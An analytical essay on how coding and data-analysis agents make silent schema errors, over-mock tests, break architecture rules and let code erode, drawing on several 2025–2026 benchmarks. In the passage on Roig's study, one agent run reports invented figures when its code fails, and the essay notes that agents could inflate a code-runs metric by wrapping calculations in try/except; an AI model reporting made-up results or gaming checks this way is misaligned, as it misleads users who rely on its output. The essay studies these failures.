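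A test that runs both files together would also pass if its customer records came from the same kind of fixture. Such a test catches mismatches between the files, as when `customers.py` returns a field under one name and `report.py` expects another. Here, both files use the same field names, but those names don't match the real data. To expose that error, a test needs at least one row with the real field names, or the program needs to check its input against a written schema.

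If someone other than the code's author prepares the test data from the real database, the data may not match the code, and the test will fail. An agent that writes both the code and the test data in one session will probably use the same name in both, so the test can pass even if the name is wrong.

### Zeros that agents noticed and zeros they kept

Agents do make this mistake in practice. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, looked for the causes of success and failure by hand in 900 recorded runs, from three models that each tried ten tasks 30 times. The models were IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all without extended reasoning. Six of the tasks involved answering questions from CSV files (tables stored as plain text) or from a SQLite database. The agent worked with the actual data and had up to 20 steps. These are the numbers of correct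 runs out of 30:

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and average age of customers, one CSV file | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Six questions, four CSV files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| One question, four CSV files, three of them irrelevant | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| One question, database with four tables | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Six questions, database with four tables | 5 | 13 | 14 |
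| One question, database with six tables, three of them irrelevant | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Many of the failures have nothing to do with schemas. Granite usually tried to work out totals by reading the CSV files instead of running code, and Maverick got stuck repeating itself endlessly in 14 of its 28 failed runs on the second task. The table therefore doesn't show how many failures were schema errors, but Roig's notes on the individual runs describe quite a few.

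The first task is a real example of the problem shown with the three invented customers. Maverick got everything right the first time in only one of its 22 correct runs. In the other 21, it first guessed a wrong column name, such as `age` for `AGE_YRS`. Its code checked whether the column existed or caught the error with `try` and `except`, so the program didn't crash and instead reported an average age of 0.0 or a total of 0 customers. Maverick then read its output file unprompted, recognised that an average age can't be 0, looked at the column names and corrected the code. DeepSeek V3.1 avoided the problem by reading the file before it wrote any code.

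So at least 21 of Maverick's 30 runs produced a silent error, and all 21 recovered. Roig doesn't attribute any of the eight failed runs to a zero that the agent left in place. One failed run ended with invented figures, 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, because the agent couldn't get its code to work. A user would find those figures much harder to question than a zero.

The recovery depended on the agent having the real data and on its wrong answer being impossible, and an agent in a software project often has neither advantage. In the task with six database questions, 0 was sometimes the correct answer because some of the companies had no matching orders. Granite filtered one query by the region code "SW" without checking which codes the table used, got 0 and never investigated. Guessed values like this were also the most common cause of Maverick's 17 failed runs on the task.

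DeepSeek was more careful but inconsistent. In some runs, when a query returned 0, it listed the status codes in the table to find out why, but then didn't list the location codes when a wrong one produced another 0. On the simpler task with one database question, it checked the region codes in 27 of 30 runs and got every run right.

In all ten of its failures on the six CSV questions, DeepSeek had read only the first few lines of each file, which showed the column names but not every value in the columns. In some runs it took "East" to mean Northeast and Southeast, though the data treated them as separate regions. In others it counted every order whose status wasn't "active" when the question asked for "inactive" ones. Both readings would be reasonable if the agent had no data to check.

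Agents made other errors even after seeing the full schema. One question asked about orders above a certain amount, such as 24,734. Granite sometimes compared that figure with `ORD_ID`, the order number, instead of `ORD_AMT`, the order value. Maverick did the same in 12 of its 28 failed runs on the six CSV questions, and in both of its failed runs on the single question about four tables. Both columns hold numbers, so the query runs and returns a plausible result, even though it would count a 50-euro order numbered 30,112 as above the threshold.

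Roig suggests that uneven amounts like 24,734 seldom appear as thresholds in training data, so models are more likely to treat the number as an identifier. Nobody has tested this explanation. Clearer schema names might help, but the agents in these runs had two fairly clear names to choose from.

In the last task in the table, all three models sometimes multiplied `ORDER_AMT` by a `BASE_PRICE` from an unnecessary table, even though `ORDER_AMT` was already the revenue from the order. This mistake accounts for all ten of DeepSeek's failures on that task. The column name could explain it, since "amount" can mean a quantity as well as a sum of money, and a quantity times a price would give revenue. The result would be far too large, but an agent with no information about the size of the business would have no sign that it was wrong.

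The samples are small, and the models were already behind the best ones when the study came out, so newer models may guess less often. The study is about data analysis, where the agent runs its code on the data and sees the answer. A coding agent that adds a report to an application may never see the production data. Its code first runs on real customers' data after the agent has finished, and the person who receives the 0 may not know that the agent had to guess.

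### An empty join and an invented column

*DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a type error led to a false conclusion. An agent called AgentPoirot had to find out whether a summer marketing campaign had affected sales. It joined a sales table, which stored dates as text such as "2023-07-01", to a marketing table, which stored them as date objects. No dates matched, so the join returned an empty table, and the agent concluded that the campaign had no impact.

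The agent should have taken the empty result to mean that no comparison had taken place. A manager who reads only the summary, "the campaign had no impact", can't tell whether the agent compared thousands of sales or none, and might cancel a campaign that worked.

The paper gives this as one example and doesn't report how often such joins failed or which model the agent used, though its main experiments, published in November 2025, used GPT-4o. It also doesn't show the code, which matters because pandas would normally raise an error on the most obvious version of this join.

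Liu and colleagues also measured the correctness of the agents' code by the share that ran without errors. AgentPoirot's code ran in 95.17% of cases and their own system's in 99.50%. The empty join would count as a success on this measure, as would an average age of 0. An agent could improve its score by wrapping every calculation in `try` and `except`.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2025) also found invented names with *DataSciBench*, a benchmark of 222 data science prompts. They tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with ten runs per prompt. OpenAI's o1-mini, although known for its reasoning, succeeded in only 29.77% of its runs, compared with 66.31% for GPT-4o. Most of o1-mini's coding errors stopped the program, and the researchers give the example of an invented column name in a CSV file.

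o1-mini made the same mistake as Maverick did with `AGE_YRS`, but its code stopped, so the failure was obvious. Maverick's code was more defensive and produced a number instead. A count of crashes would make Maverick look better at reading schemas, even if both models had guessed the name equally often.

### Mocks in tests that agents write

The shared mistake in `customers.py` and `report.py` has more chances to occur if agents often test their code against mocks. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, drawn from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained configuration files for coding agents. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author or co-author field named one, such as Claude, Copilot or Cursor.

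Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for all other commits. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. (The paper's abstract gives these two figures as shares of all commits, but its tables show that they are shares of commits that change tests.)

Some projects need more mocks than others, so the researchers also compared agents with other authors inside the same repository. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, which they call a small effect. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. The difference seems real but modest where agents do a lot of the work.

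None of this measures schema errors. The researchers searched the new lines of test code for names that contain words such as "mock", "stub", "fake" or "dummy". This finds mocks reliably (94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand contained one), but it doesn't show what the mock replaced or whether its data was right. One of their examples replaces a function that generates random identifiers, which has no schema to get wrong. Home Assistant, a home automation project, instructs agents to mock outside services with realistic data. A mock that copies a real response will have the right field names until the service changes them.

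The search also misses tests that could hide a schema error. It would count `test_age_report`, which uses `Mock`, but not `test_average_age`, which uses only a list of three made-up customers, even though both tests repeat the same wrong name.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A commit counts if it adds at least one new mock name, so authors who make larger commits will score higher. Any agent work that developers committed under their own names counts as human work, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

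Some mocks do make wrong names particularly easy to miss. Python's `MagicMock`, for example, accepts nearly any field name by default:

```python
customer = MagicMock()
customer.age        # another mock, not an error
customer.AGE_YRS    # also a mock
```

A test that checks only whether the report function ran will pass with either name. Hora and Robbes quote an instruction for agents to use `MagicMock` for configuration objects in Apache Superset, a data visualisation project. The researchers didn't check whether the real objects in any project had the fields the tests used.

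### How often this happens in software projects

None of these studies measures how often agents' code in a software project contains a silent schema error. Roig's runs come closest, but they are data analysis tasks. Ahmed lists invented columns, joins on the wrong key and confused identifiers as typical failures of agents that query company data, and describes a test with 21 questions in which a simple agent gave eight confidently wrong answers. The test doesn't separate these answers by cause. The questions had also already been turned into structured requests, and an answer took less than half a millisecond, which is too fast for a call to a language model.

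The nearest figures from software repositories are those from *SWE-Gate* for rules about data types, metadata and schemas. They measure agents' failures to fully apply a rule given in the prompt, whereas an agent that writes `age` for `AGE_YRS` doesn't know the right name.

The rates from data analysis also may not apply to software projects, such as the database layer of a web application. A software project often defines its fields in code that the agent can read, and a type checker may reject a wrong name before the program runs. Wrong names should therefore be less common than in Roig's tasks, where the agent started with an unfamiliar file. But the agent is also less likely to have the real data, so an error that does get through is less likely to be noticed.

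Counting how often wrong assumptions about data go unnoticed would require the real data, a known correct answer for each task, and a record of whether the program stopped, returned the wrong answer or recovered. Ordinary development logs don't contain all of this. The study of 20,574 coding sessions included an episode only if the developer objected, so it would miss cases where the developer believed a wrong result, such as a finding that a campaign had no impact.

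## Architecture and database rules in multi-file backends

An agent could answer each question in Roig's data analysis tasks with one or two queries. A web application needs many queries that treat the same tables consistently, and the code around them usually has to follow the project's rules for how it is organized. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured how agents' work gets worse as a prompt adds such rules.

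### A blog server in four layers

The agents had to build the backend of Conduit, a demonstration blogging site. A backend is the program on a server that receives requests from a web page or an app and sends back data. For example, when a reader marks an article as a favourite, the browser sends a request, and the backend records the choice and returns the article with its new number of favourites.

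Most backends keep their data in a database and read it with SQL queries. An object-relational mapper, or ORM, is a library that lets a program treat database rows as ordinary objects. The programmer writes `article.title`, and the ORM produces the SQL.

This experiment used a layered pattern called Clean Architecture, which assigns each piece of code to one of four layers. Routes read requests and format responses, services apply the application's own rules, repositories read and write the database, and models define what an article or a user is. Each layer has its own directory and may depend only on the layer below it. A team that later changes its database should therefore have to rewrite only the repositories, but tests of the server's responses cannot detect this benefit.

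### The same application under more rules

Every prompt included the same API contract, a document of about 500 lines that lists Conduit's 19 endpoints and what each accepts and returns. It also named one of eight web frameworks, the libraries that handle the routine work of receiving requests. Four were for Python and four for JavaScript. The remaining rules varied by level:

| Level | Rules besides the framework | Tasks |
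|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 8 |
| L1 | The four layers, or a database (SQLite or PostgreSQL) | 24 |
| L2 | The layers and a database, or a database and an ORM | 32 |
| L3 | The layers, a database and an ORM | 16 |

In each of these 80 tasks, the agent started from an empty repository and had three separate attempts. Once it had finished, a script started the server in a fresh environment, sent it 32 requests and, without inspecting the code, checked 291 assertions about the responses. These covered, for example, status codes, field types, and whether an article that a user had just marked as a favourite now counted as one.

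Three other programs searched the code for the required layers, database and ORM. A run that broke any of these rules scored zero, however well the server worked.

### How far the scores fell

The table shows the average share of assertions passed, then the share of runs that passed every assertion and followed every rule. Mini-SWE-Agent is a simple agent that works only through shell commands, while OpenHands also has tools for editing and search. An asterisk marks models that Dente and colleagues tested on only 16 of the 80 tasks to save money.

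| Agent software, model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Complete, L0 | Complete, L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 45.8% | 6.2% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 4.2% |
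| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-235B | 29.6% | 10.7% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-235B | 26.2% | 17.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5* | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5* | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5* | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2* | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% | 58.3% | 25.0% |

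Eight of these ten setups passed more than half of the assertions at L0. Those eight averaged 78% at L0, 67% at L1, 53% at L2 and 49% at L3, a fall of about 30 points. Dente and colleagues' October 2026 conference abstract still gives 30, the figure in their May version. Across all ten setups and an eleventh that barely worked even at L0, the average fall is 26.6 points.

Conduit's 291 assertions were the same at every level, so the fall doesn't come from marking the agents on more things. In *ANCHOR* (2026), another benchmark of coding rules, the share of tasks with every requirement met also falls as requirements accumulate, but a longer list is harder to complete even if each item is as easy as before. Conduit's zero for breaking a rule accounts for little of the fall, which would still average about 28 points without it.

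The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because the 16-task subset seems to exaggerate the fall. The two GPT-5-mini setups and the two Qwen3-Coder-Next setups lost an average of 32 points on the full set of 80 tasks but 43 on the subset, so the asterisked models might have lost less on the full set. The asterisked models also had only 12 runs per level, which may be why GPT-5.2 appears to recover at L3.

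A benchmark without structural rules would therefore overstate how well all these agents build a backend to a team's specification. It could also rank them in the wrong order. With OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 73.0% at L0 to GPT-5-mini's 65.8%, but only 27.6% at L3 to GPT-5-mini's 52.2%. More recent benchmarks still don't score compliance with structural rules. *BackendForge* (2026) has 56 backend tasks with 2,345 API operations, but it scores the finished services only on their responses to requests.

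### The cost of a database

To measure each rule's effect separately, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one rule, such as the same Flask application with and without PostgreSQL. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average, SQLite by 14.3 and the four layers by 9.1. Requiring an ORM lowered them by 1.5 points for one ORM and 0.6 for the other, both within the margin of error. But every task that required an ORM also required a database, so the ORM figures reflect only the effect of using an ORM instead of another way of querying the database.

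A fairly simple explanation for the database result is that the L0 prompt didn't require a database, so an agent could keep the articles in ordinary lists in memory and still pass every test. When a rule requires PostgreSQL, the agent also has to design tables, connect to the server and write queries. GPT-5.2 produced about 7,000 tokens of output per run at L0 and 23,000 at L3. Much of the "decay" may therefore come from having to get a larger program right rather than from difficulty obeying rules. The 9-point drop from the layers is better evidence of that difficulty, because the layers rearrange the code without requiring a new component.

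Written rules don't always reduce performance this much. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents with the same rules file on 12 repositories. Codex CLI's pass rate on hidden tests fell by 31.2 points, while the rates for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode each changed by less than 2.5 points. None of the four agents had to build a database layer to follow the rules, so the two studies measure the effects of rather different requirements.

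### Minimal and convention-heavy frameworks

All eight frameworks had the same contract and tests, but the scores differed widely. Agents passed 51.4% of assertions with Express, 50.7% with Koa and 49.3% with Flask, but 25.4% with Django and 24.2% with FastAPI. These figures are averages over all levels and the six setups that ran the full set.

Dente and colleagues attribute the gap to framework conventions. In Express, Koa and Flask, the programmer writes out most of what happens to a request. Django finds many parts of a program by their location and name, and FastAPI uses a function's type annotations to decide which requests to accept. In either framework, an agent can write a function that looks reasonable but behaves in unintended ways.

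This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking. Hono came last with 18.5%, though programmers use it in much the same way as Express. Hono needs an adapter to run on Node.js, which the experiment used, and the researchers suspect that training data contains few examples of this. Django and FastAPI trail by 25 or 26 points. The paper's range of 25 to 32 points for convention-heavy frameworks includes Hono, which accounts for the 32.

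The experiment was also a little unfair to Django. Four of its ten tasks required SQLAlchemy instead of Django's own ORM, and all the tasks with layers required a layout that isn't Django's. Results also varied between individual setups. Qwen3-Coder-Next with Mini-SWE-Agent passed 63.1% with FastAPI, more than with aiohttp or Fastify.

### A query that loses new articles

Dente and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 222 failed runs by cause, using the server logs, the test results and the end of each session. Qwen3-Coder-Next produced 194 of the runs and MiniMax-M2.5 produced 28. In 157 of the 222 (71%), the server started and had the right endpoints but behaved incorrectly, and the paper calls these logic errors. A human independently labelled the causes of 50 of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 49.

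Going by the published percentages, 70 of the 157 logic errors (about 45%) were in the data layer, and these made up 32% of all failed runs. Of the 70, 38 came from queries that ran but returned the wrong result, and 32 from code that crashed by misusing the database or the ORM. These figures mostly reflect one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, for which the data-layer share was 47%, compared with 30% for MiniMax-M2.5. Half of MiniMax's logic errors came from one Fastify default, which rejects certain requests with an empty body.

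The paper doesn't print a faulty query, but this invented one fits its description of an incorrect join. The code uses SQLAlchemy to list articles with their numbers of favourites:

```python
rows = (
    session.query(Article, func.count(Favorite.user_id))
    .join(Favorite, Favorite.article_id == Article.id)
    .group_by(Article.id)
    .all()
)
```

Suppose the site has an article about tea with three favourites and a new one about coffee with none. In SQLAlchemy, `join` keeps only articles that have at least one matching row in the table of favourites, so the coffee article is missing from the list. With `outerjoin`, it would appear with a count of 0. A program that kept its articles in memory could count favourites with `len(article["favorited_by"])`, which needs no join.

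If the coffee article is its author's only one, the server answers a request for that author's articles with an empty list and a success status code. Assertions that check the status code or whether `articles` is a list pass, and only an assertion that looks for the new article fails. A backend can therefore pass most of its assertions while losing people's articles, which helps explain how OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6% at L3 but completed only one run in 12.

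Now suppose the agent fixes the join and adds another so that it can return each article's tags:

```python
    .outerjoin(Favorite, Favorite.article_id == Article.id)
    .outerjoin(ArticleTag, ArticleTag.article_id == Article.id)
```

If the tea article has two tags, the database pairs each of its three favourites with each tag, and the count becomes 6 instead of 3. Django's duplicate blog posts arose in the same way. One assertion that Dente and colleagues describe checks that `favoritesCount` is an integer. The wrong count is also an integer, so it passes unless another assertion checks for the correct number, just as errors of meaning pass in data analysis.

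Misuse of an ORM tends to be easier to notice. By default, SQLAlchemy fetches an article's author only when the program asks for it. If the program has closed its database connection by then, it stops with an error, even though the query for the article was correct.

### Broken rules that the checks could miss

A test or structural check caught every failure counted in these figures, though the tests ran only after the agent had finished. The study is therefore good evidence that agents write less correct code when they have to build to a specification, but it can't measure how often they break a structural rule without anybody noticing.

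It might seem to, because at most 0.7% of the runs that passed the tests under structural rules broke one of those rules. But the checks are lenient. A program passes the ORM check if it imports SQLAlchemy, or merely lists it as a dependency, even if it then writes all its queries in plain SQL. The architecture check requires only three of the four layers and looks for imports in the wrong direction, such as a repository that uses a route. This line in a route file would pass:

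```python
from repositories.articles import ArticleRepository
```

The prompt forbids it, because routes are supposed to reach the database only through services. The server's answers would be the same either way.

The other 20 tasks had no structural check. Dente and colleagues took five finished Conduit projects, each with layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and removed features such as comments or user profiles. The agent had to read the remaining code and restore the missing feature. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 50% of these tasks with Mini-SWE-Agent and 55% with OpenHands, while Qwen3-Coder-Next managed 17% and 13%. The researchers take these low scores as a sign that the difficulty isn't limited to building from scratch. They may be right, but they had no version of these tasks without the existing structure for comparison. An agent that put its SQL straight into a route would still have counted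 as successful, and the next agent to extend that project could have copied it.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) checked 7,480 commits in 96 projects against the import rules in the projects' context files, which state which parts of the code may depend on which. Agent-assisted commits broke a rule 2.9 times per 1,000, compared with 1.6 for other commits. These rates are based on only 14 confirmed breaks, and a firm comparison would need about seven times as many commits, by the paper's estimate.

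## How design faults grow when an agent extends its own code

The damage from a design fault depends a good deal on how later code builds on it. One route that skips the service layer and calls a repository directly may do little harm. But if the next ten routes follow its pattern and the team then adds a rule to the services, such as hiding unpublished articles, the rule won't apply to any of the eleven.

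### Copying a fault, repeating it and relying on it

Agents tend to copy nearby code, as they did in Zhu, Xu and colleagues' experiment with mixed conventions. Nothing in that code marked either version as a mistake, and even a written rule doesn't always make clear which convention to follow. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* found that 33 of 184 import rules in context files were already broken when they were written, usually by older code. Nearly all of these stayed broken, so an agent that reads both the rule and the code finds that they conflict.

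A later change can also repeat logic instead of moving it into a shared function. The blog post *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes a case from an early version of SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents extend their own programs over a series of checkpoints. At the third checkpoint of a digital circuit simulator, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote `parse_literal`, a 65-line function that reads numbers such as `8'hff` (eight bits, in hexadecimal). The next checkpoint introduced a third signal value, X. The agent copied the whole function, changed it to accept X and named the 75-line copy `parse_3val_literal`. It added more than 4,500 lines by the eighth checkpoint but never merged the two functions.

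A bug seems to have been copied along with the code. In the versions printed in the post, both functions accept `8'dff`, which is marked as decimal but has hexadecimal digits, and then stop with Python's general conversion error instead of the program's own message about a bad number. Someone who fixes one function would see no sign that the other needs the same fix.

Later code may also rely on a bad interface, the form in which one part of a program passes data to another. In an example from the same post, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote a search function that leaves the file name empty in every match it returns. The model added a comment that the caller fills it in, and the existing caller does. If a later caller didn't, it would return matches without file names, and the program wouldn't crash.

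Workarounds can make a bad interface harder to repair. In the invented shop, `customers.py` returns an age of 0 when it can't find the field. Suppose a developer notices the zeros and makes a report skip them with `if c["age"] > 0`. If somebody later corrects `customers.py` to return `None` for a missing age, the report will crash, because Python can't evaluate `None > 0`.

### A toy calculation

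Suppose that each change to a project follows a convention with probability 0.95, whatever the earlier changes did. The chance that all of 20 changes follow it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

and on average one of the 20 breaks it. The 95% is invented, but it shows how a fairly reliable agent can still leave most projects with at least one deviation.

The changes stop being independent once a deviation becomes a precedent. This doesn't alter the 0.36, because a precedent can only have an effect after the first deviation. It alters how many deviations follow. If every change after the first deviation breaks the convention with probability q, the average number of deviations is

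0.64 + 7.17q

where 0.64 is the chance of at least one deviation and 7.17 is the average number of changes that come after the first. With q still at 5%, the answer is 1, as before. If q rises to 21%, the average is 2.1, and at 49% it is 4.2. I.e. the same error rate on clean code can leave very different amounts of work for whoever cleans up. (The two higher rates are those at which agents followed one or two odd files out of three in Zhu, Xu and colleagues' experiment, so they are only illustrations here.)

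Assuming that changes are independent can also overstate how quickly faults accumulate. Agents can copy good code too, and some conventions are easier to follow than others. Suppose agents always follow half of all conventions and follow the other half 90% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the chance of following a convention in 20 changes in a row, averaged across conventions, is 0.56. It would be 0.36 if agents followed every convention 95% of the time. Reviewers can also remove a deviation before an agent copies it. Measuring the actual effect requires observing agents as they build on their own code.

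### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, wrote 36 problems by hand and divided each into three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. The agent starts with an empty folder. At every later checkpoint it receives a new specification and the code it has already written, but no record of its earlier conversation. If xᵢ is the specification at checkpoint i and yᵢ is the code afterwards, then

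yᵢ = agent(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

In one problem, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches Python files for exact text or regular expressions. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The agent never sees the hidden tests or their results. The specifications describe only inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal design. If it ties the first version closely to Python, it will have to rework much of the code later.

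Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. They first give each function f a "mass", where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of source lines:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

For example, a program might have one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines, and three functions of complexity 4 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and the small ones have 4 × √9 = 12 each, so erosion is 72/108, or 67%. Because of the cutoff, a small edit can change the measure sharply in a small program. If the large function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be zero, and one extra `if` would raise it to about 65%.

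Verbosity is simpler:

verbosity = (lines that are flagged as wasteful, duplicated or both) / (all lines)

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are duplicated or flagged by a set of 137 search patterns. If a 100-line program has 20 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 40%.

The researchers ran 15 models in command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. The prompt asked only for a program that met the specification. In this table, "all tests" includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, while "core tests" cover only behaviour the current specification states or shows. Erosion and verbosity are averages over checkpoints.

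| Model | Passed all tests | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.1 | 9.7% | 40.3% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
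| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1% | 57.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Composer 2 | 6.1% | 52.6% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.1% | 53.1% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 39.8% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3 Spark | 3.1% | 29.1% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. Erosion rose from the start of a problem to its end in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%. The two copies of the circuit parser therefore look typical.

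### How one function grew from 38 lines to 240

The forge problem requires a command-line program that manages several kinds of record. Claude Opus 4.7's first version had a 38-line `main()` function. It used `argparse`, Python's standard module for reading command-line options, and then a chain of `if` statements to run one of a handful of commands. Its complexity was 13, already above the cutoff.

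The function became more complex at every one of the eight checkpoints. By the last, the agent had removed `argparse` and read the options in a loop of its own. The loop looked roughly like this:

```python
if arg == "--role":
    role = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif arg.startswith("--role="):
    role = arg.split("=", 1)[1]
    i += 1
# then the same pair of branches for six other options
```

`argparse` accepts both spellings of an option without any extra code. Perhaps the agent dropped it because the program had to report errors as JSON and `argparse` prints its own messages, but one helper function could still have handled all seven options. After the loop, a second chain of `if` statements checked the kind of record, and each branch contained another chain for the command.

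By the end, `main()` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass, by the formula above, had grown from about 80 to about 1,425. Some of that growth was unavoidable because the program had more commands to support, but the seven identical pairs of branches were avoidable.

### Growth that would happen anyway

Programs usually gain complex functions as they do more, whoever writes them, so the rise from 3.6 to 23.7 complex functions is weak evidence of decay. Claude Opus 4.5's circuit simulator grew about eightfold, from 627 lines to 5,204. If other programs grew as much, the number of complex functions per thousand lines may not have risen.

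Erosion is a better measure because it is a share. It stays the same if an agent doubles a program by adding functions much like the existing ones, but rises if the agent adds new features to functions that are already complex. But a careful programmer would also sometimes add a branch to an existing function, so the 77% needs a baseline for comparison.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents with 473 open-source Python repositories, from which they sampled up to 30 commits each:

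| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The difference in erosion is the most convincing result. Human projects became more eroded only about half the time, so adding features doesn't inevitably cause steady erosion. For verbosity, the gap between 75.5% and 68% is small, and the 68% appears only in an appendix. The flagged patterns also come partly from wasteful agent-written code, which probably makes agents look worse on this measure than a neutral set of patterns would.

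The paper reports that agents' code degrades five to seven times as fast per step as human code, but that ratio depends on what counts as a step. An agent's step is a whole new set of features, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain almost anything. An average problem has between four and five steps, which add about 0.12 to erosion at the agents' rate. An average repository has about 28, which add about 0.15 at the human rate. The totals are similar even though agents take far fewer steps, but nobody measured how much functionality each step added.

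The agents' higher average levels are harder to dismiss. Erosion is between 0.32 and 0.37 in every group of repositories, from hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars to major frameworks, so the gap doesn't come only from comparing agents with famous projects. It could still come from the kind of program, since command-line tools need a lot of branching to read their input. The fairest comparison would have been with human programmers working on the same 36 problems, but none attempted them.

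A high score doesn't always indicate a fault either. The Hugging Face Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because its convention is to keep a separate implementation for each family of models, even when that repeats code.

It is also unclear how much erosion hurts the agent's next attempt. The share of runs that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, and the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times, but this may be because later checkpoints are harder. Erosion had a correlation of only −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.167 with its cost. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Showing that bad structure causes later failures would take a controlled comparison of the same work on clean and eroded code.

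Evidence from ordinary projects is mixed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, cites an analysis by the company GitClear in which the share of copied lines rose and the share of moved lines fell, which suggests less refactoring. It also cites a study of thousands of GitHub repositories in which many of the problems that AI-authored commits introduced remained in the latest version. But *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural problems after Java projects adopted agents.

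### Asking the agent for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two other prompts with three of the models. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to avoid very large functions, long chains of `if` statements, needless checks and similar habits. In the "plan-first" prompt, they told it to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

| Model | Erosion: basic | Erosion: anti-slop | Erosion: plan-first | Passed: basic | Passed: anti-slop | Passed: plan-first |
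|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human repository. This means much of the agents' poor structure in the comparison above came from a prompt that didn't include instructions to structure the code better. The anti-slop prompt lists some of the habits that the measures penalise, so the scores may overstate how much easier the code became to change.

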